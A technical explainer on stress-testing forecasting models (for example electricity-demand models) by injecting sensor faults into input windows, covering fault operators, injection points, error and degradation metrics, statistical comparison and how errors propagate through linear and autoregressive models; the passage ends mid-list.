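# Stress-testing forecasting models by injecting anomalous input data

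## What is a stress test with injected anomalies?

A stress test with injected anomalies checks how a trained forecasting model responds to faulty input data. The tester corrupts a copy of some real input data in a specified way, runs the model on both the original and the corrupted version, and compares the two forecasts. For example, the tester might raise temperature readings by ten degrees, delete six hours of records, or insert one extreme spike. The aim is to learn how far such faults throw off the forecasts before anyone relies on the model.

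Stress testing matters because people act on forecasts. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, 2026) lists energy dispatch, financial risk management, clinical monitoring and infrastructure planning as fields where forecasts feed directly into decisions. A grid operator who trusts a forecast based on data from a broken sensor may schedule too much or too little generation.

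### A model of electricity demand

Suppose that at noon each day, a model forecasts a city's electricity demand in megawatts for each of the next 24 hours. It uses demand over the past week, temperature (readings up to noon and the weather service's forecast after that), the hour, the weekday and any holidays.

Each of these inputs is a predictor. Past demand is the history of the target, the quantity the model forecasts. Temperature and the calendar are outside predictors. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), whose survey of the field in *Forecasting* has a nearly identical energy example, call them exogenous variables, which add information but which the model does not have to forecast.

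The input window is the past data that goes into one forecast, here 168 hourly readings. The horizon is how far ahead the model forecasts, here 24 steps. Both vary a lot between studies. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) gave every model 96 hours of history and had it forecast 6 hours ahead on two datasets and 96 hours ahead on two others.

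To train such a model, its builders slide the window along several years of records. At each position, the model uses the data in the window to forecast the demand that follows. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters until these forecasts are close to the actual demand. A frozen model is one whose parameters and preprocessing stay as training left them throughout the test.

Most models preprocess their inputs by rescaling them. If the rescaling uses an average from the training data, that average stays the same during the test. Chronos-2 is a time-series foundation model, pretrained on many series and then used on new ones without further training. It instead rescales each window by that window's own mean and standard deviation, as *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) describes. Injecting an anomaly into the window therefore changes the mean, even though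 the rescaling rule stays fixed.

Two measures of error come up constantly. Write y for the demand that actually occurred, ŷ for the forecast, and n for the number of forecast hours:

- Mean absolute error (MAE) = (1/n) Σ |y − ŷ|
- Mean squared error (MSE) = (1/n) Σ (y − ŷ)²

Suppose one model's forecast is off by 200 MW in each of four hours, so its MAE is 200 and its MSE is 40,000. Another model's forecast is off by 100, 100, 100 and 500 MW. Its MAE is also 200, but its MSE is 70,000 because squaring gives the 500 MW error most of the weight. Injected faults often produce very large errors in a few hours, so the choice of measure can change how serious a fault looks.

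### One moment, two inputs

A tester picks a moment in the past, say noon on 14 January, runs the frozen model on the data as recorded, and saves the 24 forecasts. The tester then applies a fault operator, which is a rule for damaging data, with its settings written down. For instance, the rule might add 10 degrees to every temperature reading from the previous 48 hours. The 10 degrees is the severity, which the tester can raise or lower. Next, the tester runs the same model on the damaged data and saves the second set of forecasts. The true demand for the following 24 hours is already on file, so the tester compares both sets of forecasts with it.

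The two runs differ only in their input history, which is clean in one and corrupted in the other. Windmann and colleagues argue that scoring both against the same target lets the tester attribute any change in error to the injected fault. A tester can check the setup by giving both runs the same data, which should produce no change in error. *Beyond Average Error through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) includes this control and reports zero change in all 400 of its profiles, across models and random seeds. If a test fails this control, something other than the injected fault is affecting the error, such as random sampling inside the model.

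Comparing the forecasts at one moment is never enough, though, because a fault can improve a forecast by luck. If the model was about to forecast too low and the fault pushes the forecast up, the damaged input can give the better result. Testers therefore repeat the comparison over many windows and report a summary, usually a ratio or difference between the faulted error and the clean error.

Zhao and colleagues want the fault operator and its settings recorded with every test case. This seems right, because "error rose by 30 percent" means little without knowing whether the thermometer was off by one degree or fifteen.

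### Why low held-out error says little about damaged inputs

Forecasters normally judge a model on held-out data, which are records kept out of training. The textbook section *3.4 Evaluating forecast accuracy* explains that because these data played no part in fitting the model, they should give a reliable indication of its accuracy on new data. This is true only of average accuracy, and only when the new data are roughly similar to the held-out data.

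Average error hides how badly a model handles rare faults. If one window in a thousand contains a sensor fault, and the model's error on that window is ten times its usual error, the average rises by only 0.9 percent. A rival model with the same usual error that is unaffected by the fault would therefore score less than one percent better, a difference that is easy to miss.

Held-out data also tend to be cleaner than the data a model will meet in service, because the people who prepare datasets reasonably discard the worst stretches. Windmann and colleagues took two of their datasets, on air quality in Beijing and on a wind farm, from larger archives. They split each record wherever the target had a gap of more than a day and kept one long segment. This removed the long outages before any model was scored, and the faults in their tests are ones they injected themselves.

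Suppose two simple models forecast a city's electricity demand for the next 24 hours and have the same held-out error. One repeats the latest reading for every hour, and the other repeats the reading from the same hour a day earlier. If the latest reading is 1,000 MW too high, the first model's forecast is 1,000 MW too high for all 24 hours, while the second's is too high for only one. Their held-out errors don't show this difference in sensitivity to a bad reading.

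Zhao and colleagues add a concern specific to foundation models. Developers pretrain these models on huge public collections that outsiders cannot fully audit, so the "held-out" series may have been in the training data, and a low error may partly reflect recall. Damaging a window at test time only partly addresses this problem. The damaged window is new to the model even if the original was not, but the forecast is still scored against the original recorded outcome, so a model that had memorised the series might still do well by recalling it.

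### Four practices that look similar

A backtest makes a forecast from a past date, called the origin, and compares it with what happened. *Rolling Origin* (Svetunkov, 2025) distinguishes between doing this once and repeating it as the origin moves forward. The argument for repeating it is that an outlier or level shift can make a poor model win a single comparison. A backtester therefore leaves the data unchanged and uses many origins to reduce the effect of such anomalies, while a stress tester keeps the origin fixed and adds an anomaly. The two methods combine easily, since the backtest supplies forecasts on unaltered data to compare with the stress test's forecasts.

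Training on contaminated data is the practice most easily confused with stress testing, because the literature on both talks about "robust forecasting with anomalies". In *RobustTSF*, Cheng, Wen and colleagues (2024)
put the anomalies in the training set. They altered a share of the points in two public datasets, of electricity use and road traffic, by adding a constant, overwriting the value or adding large random noise. They then trained models on the altered data and took their main scores on a clean test set. With 30 percent of the electricity readings overwritten, an ordinary model trained on squared error had an MAE of 0.305, against 0.187 with no injected anomalies. Their method, which skips training windows that look anomalous near the end, had an MAE of 0.194 on the same contaminated data (all in standardised units, at the best training epoch). The method therefore copes well with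 anomalies in the training data, but these scores don't show how the trained model performs when its latest inputs contain anomalies.

There is some direct evidence that one does not bring the other. In *Contrastive Time-Series Forecasting with Anomalies*, Ekstrand, Taghiyarrenani and Nowaczyk (2025) trained RobustTSF on clean traffic data and added a prolonged bump to the test inputs. Its MAE rose from 0.193 to 0.514. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since RobustTSF is designed for isolated bad points and Ekstrand and colleagues were promoting a competing method trained on bumps of this shape. Adding a constant to 10 percent of points raised the error only to 0.258.

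An anomaly detector flags suspicious readings, and its users score it by counting hits, misses and false alarms. A stress test instead measures the forecast's error, and nobody needs to find the anomaly because the tester put it there. If the demand model runs behind a filter that catches bad thermometer readings, the test should include the filter, because the result would otherwise describe a setup that nobody uses.

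The last related method is scenario forecasting, where the forecaster feeds in a hypothetical future. The textbook section *9.3 Forecasting* gives a model of daily electricity demand a constant 26 degrees for the next 14 days as an illustration, although real weather forecasts would have been available. This is mechanically very close to a stress test, since both involve overwriting the temperature and running the model. But the scenario forecaster wants to know what demand would be *if* it were 26 degrees, so the forecast should change with the temperature. In the stress test, the 26 degrees is a false reading and the city is having its usual weather, so any difference from the clean forecast is caused by the false reading.

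### Measurement faults and real changes

Interpreting almost any stress test depends on whether the injected anomaly represents a measurement fault, which leaves the true outcome the same, or a real change, which alters the outcome along with the input. Suppose a model forecasts electricity demand, and its temperature readings jump by ten degrees. If the thermometer has failed, demand is unaffected, and the right forecast is the one the model would have made from correct readings. If a heat wave has arrived, people turn on their air conditioners and demand climbs, so a forecast that stays where it was is now badly wrong.

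Statisticians make a closely related distinction between additive outliers and innovation outliers, which Petropoulos and colleagues trace to a 1972 paper by Fox. An additive outlier distorts a recorded value without affecting the underlying process. An innovation outlier is a shock to the process itself, so it also affects later values.

Work by Bishi and colleagues shows how completely the verdict can turn on this. They consider models that, like Chronos-2, subtract each window's mean before forecasting and add it back afterwards. For any such model f, any window x and any constant b,

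f(x + b) = f(x) + b.

If every reading in the window rises by b, the forecast also rises by exactly b. Suppose the demand model, simplified to use only past demand, forecasts 4,100 MW for an hour in which actual demand is 4,000 MW, an error of 100 MW. Raising every reading in the window by 500 MW raises the forecast to 4,600 MW, whatever caused the higher readings. If the cause is a large factory that opened before the window began, actual demand is 4,500 MW and the error is still 100 MW. If the cause is a miscalibrated meter, actual demand is still 4,000 MW and the error is 600 MW.

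Bishi and colleagues conclude only that a level shift shared by input and outcome adds no error, however large it is. The harmful case follows from the same equation. They also checked the property on released models. Shifting a real window by 1,000 units changed the MAE of Chronos-2 by 0.78 percent, which they attribute to low-precision arithmetic, and the deviation was negligible for TimesFM, another foundation model. The equation requires the shift to cover the entire window. In the first days after the factory opens, the window contains both old and new levels, so the guarantee no longer applies.

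So no model can be right in both cases if the window is its only input. Insensitivity to recent data is not good in itself, either. A model that ignored recent data and always forecast the average demand for that hour and weekday would pass every test built from faulty demand and temperature readings, but it would miss the heat wave completely.

Most injected-anomaly tests are limited to measurement faults because these leave the true outcome unchanged, so forecasts can be scored against existing data. Scoring a forecast under a heat wave that never happened would require knowing what demand would have been, which was never recorded. Windmann and colleagues therefore exclude shifts in the underlying process from their benchmark, as scoring them could require outcomes from a detailed simulator of the physical system.

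Ekstrand and colleagues instead made up the outcomes. They fitted a curve to one real anomalous event, a rise followed by a slow decay, and added it to series of cash demand at ATMs. In the input-only condition, the bump affected only the history. In the other, it continued into the forecast period, so they added it to the true outcome as well. For TimesNet, one of six forecasting models they compared, MAE was 0.232 on clean data, 0.276 with the input-only bump and 0.369 when the bump continued into the outcome. All six models had their highest MAE in the last condition. This suggests that failing to follow a real change can add more error than reacting to a false one. However, the position of the anomaly may also explain some of the difference, because the input-only bump starts in the first half of the window and the continuing bump starts close to its end. The outcomes in the second condition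 are also only as realistic as the assumption that a disturbance continues along the fitted curve.

Actual emergencies often mix real changes with data faults. Zhao and colleagues give the example of Winter Storm Uri, which struck Texas in February 2021 and brought record heating demand, frozen power plants and correlated sensor outages at the same time. The demand was real and had to go into the forecast, while the sensor outages were faults. Their other example, the COVID-19 lockdowns, was entirely a real change. Electricity-demand models made errors several times their usual size because people had changed how they lived. A test that damages inputs and keeps the old outcomes could have exposed a weakness to the sensor outages in Texas, but it could not have reproduced the lockdowns, because demand itself changed.

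## How is the test run, from loading the model to scoring its forecasts?

Most of a stress test is bookkeeping, because someone else should be able to recompute every score from the records. In outline:

```
load the model, scaler, gap-filling rule, column order and library versions
check that the model reproduces its stored clean forecasts

for each test window:
    truth = actual outcomes, from an untouched copy of the data
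    clean = forecast from the window as recorded
    for each fault, severity and random seed:
        damaged = copy of the window with the fault injected
        faulted = forecast from damaged, or a note that the model failed
        save truth, clean, faulted and the fault's settings

compute all scores from the saved records
```

### Loading the model and everything around it

A saved model file often doesn't contain everything needed to produce a forecast. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018) explains that the recommended file in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, contains the learned parameters and a few stored quantities such as running averages. If the builders scaled their data in a separate program, the tester also needs the scaler's mean and standard deviation, the rule for filling gaps, and the order of the input columns, which are stored elsewhere.

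Using the wrong scaler distorts every forecast, including those made from clean data, without producing an error message. Suppose demand in the training data averaged 4,000 MW with a standard deviation of 500 MW, so that a reading of 4,500 MW enters the model as 1.0. A tester without the original scaler might fit a new one to the test period, where the mean is 4,400 MW and the standard deviation is 600 MW. The same reading would then enter as 0.17.

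In *Fair Benchmarking in Short‐Term Load Forecasting*, Xing and Kaheh (2026) trained the same type of neural network to forecast hourly electricity demand under two preprocessing pipelines, and its root mean squared error differed by about a factor of ten. They retrained the network for each pipeline, so the result doesn't show how much error comes from loading a trained network with the wrong preprocessing. But it does mean that the model being tested has to be defined as the network together with its preprocessing.

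Many forecasters build their scalers and tree-based models with scikit-learn, a Python library. A model saved under one version may load under another, but scikit-learn's *Model persistence* warns that this is unsupported and can lead to "different and unexpected results". The library issues a warning when versions differ, and a tester can set that warning to stop the program. The same page recommends storing the library versions, the training code, a reference to the training data and the cross-validation score with the model. It also warns that several common file formats can run arbitrary code when opened, so a tester should load them only from a trusted source.

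Two PyTorch settings need separate checks. Some networks contain dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Inkawhich warns that users must put the model into evaluation mode before forecasting, or results will be inconsistent. A model with dropout still on would fail the control in which both runs get identical data. The other setting, `strict=False`, makes the loader ignore layers whose names don't match. This is useful for reusing parts of a network, but here it could leave some layers with random starting values.

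The best protection against all of these mistakes is to reproduce some old forecasts. The builders supply a few dozen input windows and the model's forecasts from them, and the tester checks that the reloaded model gives the same numbers. If it doesn't, one way to find the cause, from the PyTorch forum thread *Inconsistent results after loading torch model*, is to feed one fixed input directly into the model before saving and after loading. Matching outputs point to a difference in data processing, while different outputs mean that the loading failed or that something in the model is still random.

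Checking that a rerun gives the same numbers requires a tolerance. PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, or between ordinary processors and graphics processors, even with identical seeds (*Reproducibility*, 2026). One reason is that computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. These differences are often tiny. When Liang (2026) reran the experiments in *Validated Data Onboarding for AI Demand Forecasting on U.S. Building Meter Data* on the same machine, most models' predictions matched exactly and those of a random forest matched to about 10⁻¹². Models that use low-precision arithmetic can differ by far more, as with the 0.78 percent change in Chronos-2's error. A sensible tolerance is well below the smallest fault effect the tester wants to detect. If the tester is looking for errors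 of 50 MW, a disagreement of 0.1 MW is harmless.

Someone who downloads a pretrained public model may find that it comes without stored forecasts. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues, 2025) is an example of a test that ran a pretrained weather model without retraining it. If there are no stored forecasts, the tester can save the first clean run and compare later runs with it. This can catch software changes made during the test, but not a mistake that was already present in the first run.

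### Where to inject the fault

Before readings reach a deployed model, a range check typically rejects impossible values, an imputer fills the resulting gaps, and a scaler converts everything to standard units. The tester can inject a fault into the raw feed, between the imputer and the scaler, or into the scaled numbers, and this choice can determine the result.

Take a thermometer reading of 14 degrees, where the reading an hour earlier was 13.5. The range check rejects anything below −30 or above 45 degrees. The imputer repeats the last valid reading. The scaler subtracts 12 and divides by 8, so the undamaged reading enters the model as 0.25. Here is what enters instead under two faults:

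| Injection point | Reading 10 degrees too high | Reading 40 degrees too high |
|---|---|---|
| Raw feed | 1.50 | 0.19 (rejected, replaced by 13.5 degrees) |
| After check and imputer | 1.50 | 5.25 |
| After scaling | 1.50 | 5.25 |

A 40-degree fault is very large when injected after the range check. In the raw feed it is almost entirely removed, because the check rejects the 54-degree reading and the imputer replaces it with a value close to the true temperature. The 10-degree fault gets through wherever it is injected, since 24 degrees is a plausible temperature, so in the raw feed it is likely to do more harm than the 40-degree fault. A tester who tried only the 40-degree fault there would wrongly conclude that the system is safe from broken thermometers.

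The last row requires converting degrees to scaled units. An error of 40 degrees is 5 scaled units, so adding 40 to the scaled value would simulate an error of 320 degrees.

Real checks catch some faults more reliably than others. Liang injected six types of fault into hourly meter data from twelve US buildings and ran a set of automatic checks on the data. At the higher of two fault rates, the checks caught every missing value, negative value and hundredfold unit error, 93 percent of spikes, and only 68 percent of stuck readings. Some meters naturally repeat a value for many hours, so a reading stuck for eight hours looks the same as normal behaviour. At the lower rate, faults in 108 of 105,408 training rows raised a forecasting model's scaled error from 0.760 to 1.415. After detection and repair, the error was 0.729. The experiment suggests which faults a similar filter would stop before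 they reached a frozen model, but it doesn't measure the harm damaged inputs would do to one, because the faults were in the training data.

Filters can also make forecasts worse. The first version of Liang's filter discarded or withheld 22,033 readings as suspect, but only 19 of them were injected faults. One meter lost 97.9 percent of its training year. Forecasts after this cleaning were 25 percent worse than those from a model trained on the corrupted data. A stress test should therefore run the clean data through the same filter as the damaged data, and compare the clean error with and without the filter. If the filter removes so many good readings that the clean error rises, the degradation ratio falls, and the model can look more robust than it is.

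The right injection point depends on what the tester wants to know. Injecting faults into the raw feed tests the whole system that an operator would run. Injecting them after scaling tests the model alone, which makes it easier to compare models from teams with different filters. Windmann and colleagues add faults to standardised data so that fault sizes are comparable across sensors. Their models receive missing readings already filled with the last valid value and without any flag, so models that can use such a flag go untested. Reporting how many raw-feed faults passed the filter helps to interpret a finding of no harm, which could mean either that the model handled the faults or that the filter removed them.

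Injecting anomalies into the raw feed also keeps derived inputs consistent with the altered data. If a model uses both the hourly temperature and the daily average, a bad reading changes both. Editing only the hourly column leaves the average unchanged, a combination that a broken thermometer could not produce.

In the demand model, Tuesday's demand is both an input to Wednesday's forecast and the outcome that Monday's forecast is scored against. If the tester damages the demand series and then reads the true outcomes from the same file, Monday's forecast gets a worse score for not predicting a meter fault. The outline therefore takes the outcomes from an untouched copy.

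### Making the fault and recording what happens

*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for forecasting with faulty inputs, defines a fault operator as a function T_Θ, where Θ stands for all its settings. All operators with the same mechanism form a fault family. For example, "the thermometer reads too high" is a family, and "ten degrees too high for the last 48 hours" is one member.

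The tester draws random settings, such as the hour at which a spike occurs, from a random number generator with a recorded seed, so that anyone can recreate the same fault. Liang also logs the original and corrupted value of every altered reading. A second program then checks each difference between the clean and corrupted data against this log before any model runs. This would catch the common programming error of changing the original data as well as the copy.

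The position of a fault needs recording even when it isn't random. In *TS-Fault*, Zhao and colleagues place faults in the stretches of data that forecasts are likely to depend on most. They choose each stretch using a score that includes how much a reference model's forecast changes when that stretch is hidden. This finds weaknesses efficiently, but the average damage is probably greater than it would be if a sensor failed at random moments.

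Models can also fail to return a usable forecast. A missing value in the input may turn the whole forecast into missing values, and an extreme one may crash the program. If the tester leaves the failed windows out of the average error, a model that crashes on the hardest 5 percent of cases can appear more accurate than one that forecasts them poorly. The tester should report the failure rate separately. When averaging the errors, the tester can reasonably replace each failed forecast with whatever the operator would fall back on, such as the demand at the same hour a week earlier.

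### Scoring a single fault

Write ŷ for the clean forecast, ŷ′ for the faulted forecast, E for the clean error and E′ for the faulted error. Three measures cover most of what testers report:

- Change in forecast = (1/n) Σ |ŷ′ − ŷ|
- Change in error = E′ − E
- Degradation ratio = E′ / E

The change in forecast is calculated without the true outcome, so a fault can move the forecast a long way without changing the error. Suppose actual demand is 4,000 MW, the clean forecast is 4,150 MW and the faulted forecast is 3,850 MW. The error is 150 MW both times, but the forecast has moved by 300 MW, and an operator relying on the faulted forecast would have scheduled too little generation instead of too much. If the error measure is MAE, the change in error is never larger than the change in forecast.

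The change in error and the degradation ratio can disagree about which model is better. Consider three models and one fault:

| Model | Clean error | Faulted error | Change in error | Degradation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.25 |

B has a worse ratio than A because its error triples while A's only doubles. But B's forecasts are better with both clean and faulty data, so B is the better choice for accuracy.

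Windmann and colleagues point out that, on road-traffic data, a simple method that repeats the values from a day earlier had an error under its worst fault 1.21 times its clean error, against 1.68 times for PatchTST, a neural network. The simple method's ratio was lower largely because its clean error was so high. Under each method's worst fault, PatchTST's error was about half as large, at 0.759 against 1.537.

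The ratio still matters when someone plans around a model's usual error. Suppose a grid operator keeps spare generation equal to 2.5 times that error. With model A, the reserve is 1.00, which covers the error of 0.80 on faulted input. With model B, the reserve is 0.25, so an operator who trusted B because of its good record would not have enough to cover its error of 0.30.

The choice between B and C also depends on p, the share of forecasts that faults affect. A model's overall error is (1 − p)E + pE′, which is 0.10 + 0.20p for B and 0.20 + 0.05p for C. B is therefore better until faults affect two-thirds of all forecasts, and few sensors are that unreliable. But if a mistake during a fault does much more harm than an ordinary one, C could be the better choice at a far lower fault rate.

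Ratios from different error measures also aren't comparable, because a fault that doubles every error gives a ratio of 2 with MAE and 4 with MSE. A very small error on clean data can make an ordinary increase in error look dramatic. In *TS-Fault*, the models N-BEATS and FEDformer had similar average increases in MSE, 21.1 and 23.2, but average ratios of 54.6 and 22.6. Zhao and colleagues give this pair as a reason to report the absolute change beside the ratio.

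The score also depends on whether the errors are averaged before or after dividing. If two windows have clean errors of 1 and 100 and faulted errors of 10 and 100, averaging the two ratios gives (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5. Averaging the errors first and then dividing gives 110/101, or about 1.09. The first figure is high mainly because of one window that was easy to forecast before the fault was added. Windmann and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging the errors within each dataset before dividing.

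### Scoring a family and comparing rankings

A family contains many possible faults, and a tester can summarise them by the average or by the worst. With ℓ for the error on one window, *TS-Fault* defines them as:

- Average error = the mean of ℓ over both windows and settings Θ
- Worst-case error = the largest value, over all settings Θ, of the mean of ℓ over windows

The average depends on how often each setting comes up. If half the tests use very mild faults, the average will look reassuring. The worst case doesn't have this problem, but it is still an average over windows in the worst setting, so a single disastrous forecast can go unnoticed.

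Studies also define "worst" differently. Windmann and colleagues average over severities within each type of fault and take the largest average. Suppose a drifting sensor gives errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 at three severities, and a data gap gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. By their rule the gap is worse, with an average of 0.6 against 0.5. By the definition in *TS-Fault*, the worst case would be the strong drift, at 1.0, if both faults belonged to one family.

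Each setting's average comes from a limited number of windows and is partly luck, so taking the maximum tends to select the unluckiest setting. The more settings a tester tries, the higher the apparent worst case will be, even if all of them are equally harmful. Rerunning the worst setting on fresh windows gives a fairer figure.

To see whether an ordinary accuracy ranking predicts performance under faults, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation. For m models without ties,

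ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (m(m² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the order is the same in both rankings, and −1 means that it is reversed.

The sign of the rank correlation can depend on which measure is compared with clean error. By clean error, the three models in the table rank B, C, A. By faulted error they rank C, B, A, which gives ρ = 0.5. By degradation ratio they rank C, A, B, which gives ρ = −0.5. The same experiment can therefore support both the claim that accurate models stay accurate under faults and the claim that they are more fragile.

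The ratio version is arithmetically biased towards the second conclusion. If a fault added the same error to every model, the most accurate model would have the highest ratio and the least accurate the lowest, giving ρ = −1, even though the models' ranking by error would not change. In *TS-Fault*, Zhao and colleagues rank robustness by a version of this ratio, the median percentage increase in error. Using the median keeps a few extreme cases from deciding the ranking, but it doesn't remove the bias.

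### How much of a difference is chance?

Repeating a run with new seeds shows how much a score depends on where the faults fall. Lizerbram and colleagues used 30 seeds for each noise level. Windmann and colleagues drew their test windows and faults five times, with 10,000 windows each time, and one model's ratio for its worst fault still varied by 0.106 between draws. These seeds affect only the test, so a claim about a type of model, rather than one trained copy of it, also needs several training runs.

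The tester should run every model on the same windows with the same faults. Some windows are hard for every model, and subtracting one model's error from another's largely cancels that shared difficulty. For example, if each model's error has a standard deviation of 0.30 across windows, the difference between two models' errors has a standard deviation of 0.42 on separate, unrelated windows, but only 0.13 on shared windows where the errors have a correlation of 0.9. Getting the same precision from separate windows would take ten times as many.

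However, the windows overlap, so ten thousand of them are not ten thousand independent tests. The demand model uses a week of history, so forecasts made at noon on consecutive days share six days of input. If it forecast every hour, consecutive windows would share 167 of their 168 readings and 23 of their 24 outcomes.

Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026) measured the effect of overlapping windows in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, using models that recognise human activities from motion sensors. Letting neighbouring windows overlap by 75 percent produced almost four times as many test cases, but only 1.75 to 1.94 times as much information. In simulations where two models were equally good, a standard test that treated the windows as independent gave false positives 16.9 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent. The exact figures won't carry over from classification to forecasting,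 but the cause is the same, since neighbouring windows reuse the same data and tend to share the same errors.

A common remedy is the block bootstrap. It estimates uncertainty by resampling whole stretches of time, which keeps neighbouring errors together:

1. For each forecast, subtract model B's faulted error from model A's.
2. Put the differences in time order and draw blocks of consecutive values at random, with replacement, until the new series is as long as the old one.
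3. Record its mean, and repeat several hundred times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the means.

If the range excludes zero, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. *Training on the Future* (2026) uses 500 repetitions and blocks twice as long as the seasonal cycle. For hourly data with a daily pattern, each block would be 48 hours. The intervals are too narrow if errors stay correlated for longer than a block. To put an interval on a degradation ratio, the tester resamples clean and faulted errors together and recalculates the ratio each time.

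Injected faults can make the correlation last longer. A 48-hour fault in the raw feed affects eight or nine consecutive noon forecasts of the demand model. Together, those forecasts are close to a single test of one fault, and two-day blocks would split them between blocks.

To test how a model will do at new sites, the tester should resample sites rather than time periods. *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses 36 forecast origins from only nine series. Its main significance test uses one average per series, and with nine averages the smallest p-value it can produce is about 0.004. More forecasts from the same nine series would not lower that limit.

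### Why tuning on the test's own faults spoils it

If a developer learns that the test uses temperature spikes of 40 degrees and adds a rule that rejects any hourly jump above 35, the model will pass. A 30-degree spike will still get through, but the test can no longer reveal that weakness. The same problem is harder to see when a developer trains on the test's fault operators, or tries fifty configurations and keeps the one with the lowest error on faulted data. Testing on new windows does not solve this, because the developer has fitted the system to the type of fault.

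To avoid fitting models to the test faults, Windmann and colleagues reserve seven fault types for training and score models on eight others. They also select their models on clean data only. To test the effect of that rule, they tried selecting on validation data containing the same eight fault types that they use for scoring. The choice of model changed in 18 of 28 searches. For models trained on extra faults, the average improvement in the worst-fault ratio on the Beijing air-quality data rose from 0.039 to 0.090. Even so, 10 of 12 comparisons had the same direction as before. The larger improvement may be real for those eight faults, but a tester can find out whether it extends to other faults only by using ones that played no part in building or choosing the model.

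## How does a bad input value reach the forecast?

The same bad reading can change one model's forecast by thousands of megawatts and leave another's unchanged, because models calculate their forecasts from the input in different ways. In a few basic models, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand.

### Linear models

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. If one input is wrong by δ and its coefficient is β, then

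change in forecast = β × δ.

Suppose the demand model is linear and adds 50 MW for every degree Celsius. The true temperature is 18°C, but the feed has switched to Fahrenheit and delivers 64.4. The model reads this as Celsius, an error of 46.4 degrees, so the forecast rises by 50 × 46.4 = 2,320 MW. The model has no limit on this effect, so doubling the input error doubles the forecast error, even if the input is far outside the range of the training data.

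A range check with an upper limit of 45°C would reject a reading of 64.4. But on a 7°C morning, the Fahrenheit feed would send 44.6, which would pass the check and make the forecast 1,880 MW too high.

A faulty reading often enters a model in more than one place. Suppose the 50 MW per degree consists of 30 for the current temperature and 20 for the average over the past 24 hours. If only the latest reading is 10 degrees too high, the forecast rises by 300 MW through the first term and 8 MW through the second. If the thermometer has read 10 degrees too high all day, the forecast rises by the full 500 MW.

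To see what this does to the error, write e for the clean forecast minus the true outcome. The squared error on the faulty input is

(e + βδ)² = e² + 2eβδ + (βδ)².

The middle term is positive in some windows and negative in others. If the clean errors average zero and are unrelated to the fault, the term cancels out over many windows, and the MSE rises by (βδ)². Doubling the severity therefore quadruples the added MSE. Curves that flatten or fall as severity increases need another explanation.

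### Errors in the target's own history

A first-order autoregression forecasts the next value from the latest one alone. With a coefficient of 0.8, the forecast keeps 80 percent of the latest value's distance from the long-run mean. The model applies the same rule to the first forecast to get the second, and so on. An error of 10 in the latest value therefore adds 8 to the first forecast, 6.4 to the second and 5.12 to the third. In general, an error of δ adds 0.8^h × δ at step h.

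Simple exponential smoothing works differently. It keeps a running level, which it updates with each reading, and its forecast for every horizon is the current level. With a weight of 0.3,

new level = 0.3 × latest reading + 0.7 × old level.

An error of 10 in the latest reading therefore adds 3 to the forecast at every horizon. The table compares both models with a forecast that repeats the latest reading.

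| Added to the forecast by an error of 10 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 24 | Average over 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, coefficient 0.8 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.12 | 0.05 | 1.66 |
| Exponential smoothing, weight 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Repeating the latest reading | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The autoregression does worse than smoothing in the next hour but better over the whole day, so which one looks more robust can depend on the horizon a tester scores.

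The models also differ in how quickly they recover. Once a correct reading arrives, the autoregression no longer uses the bad one, and its forecasts return to normal. Under smoothing, the effect of the bad reading shrinks from 3 to 2.1 and then to 1.47. If the fault continues, the effect builds up, and after five readings that are each 10 too high, the level is 8.3 too high. Petropoulos and colleagues call exponential smoothing "quite robust", which is true against isolated spikes when the weight is low. With a weight of 0.9, however, 90% of a spike in the latest reading would reach the forecast.

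In *The effect of additive outliers on the forecasts from ARIMA models*, Ledolter (1989) studied a classical family of models that includes the autoregression above. He derived how much the mean squared forecast error grows when the forecaster ignores a single additive outlier in the series. The error grows for two reasons: the outlier carries over into the forecast, and it biases the coefficients estimated from the series. In several special cases, the total increase was small unless the outlier was close to the forecast origin. Chen and Liu (1993) start from the same two causes.

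In a test of a frozen model, a bad value affects the forecast only through the carry-over, because training fixed the coefficients before the fault occurred. The fault's distance from the end of the window is therefore an important setting. In models with a daily cycle, other positions are sensitive too. If the demand model has a large coefficient on the reading from 24 hours before the hour it is forecasting, a bad value there matters just as much as one at the end of the window.

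Ledolter found that an outlier considerably widens prediction intervals, the ranges given around forecasts, even when the forecast itself barely moves. The intervals widen because the outlier inflates the estimate of how noisy the series is. A frozen model would avoid this problem if it stored its noise estimate from training, but not if it estimated the noise from each new window. A tester who scores only the central forecast would miss the effect.

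Removing outliers before forecasting doesn't always improve the forecast. *Outliers in Time Series*, a 1988 US Census Bureau study, fitted ARIMA models to sixty monthly series and found outliers in 44 of them. Adjusting the outliers left the average error of forecasts one to three months ahead the same or lower in 31 of these series and raised it in the other 13. One possible reason is that some of the outliers were real changes. If demand truly jumps by 10 in the autoregression, later demand will be higher by 8, 6.4 and 5.12 on average, exactly as the model forecasts. Deleting the jump would then cause an error of the same size as a false reading does.

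### Feeding forecasts back as inputs

The autoregression is an example of recursive forecasting, where each forecast becomes an input to the next. With a single coefficient below 1, the effect of an error shrinks at every step. With more coefficients, it can grow first. Suppose a model adds 0.5 times the latest value and 0.3 times the value before it. An error of 10 in the latest reading then has these effects:

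- Step 1: 0.5 × 10 = 5
- Step 2: 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.5
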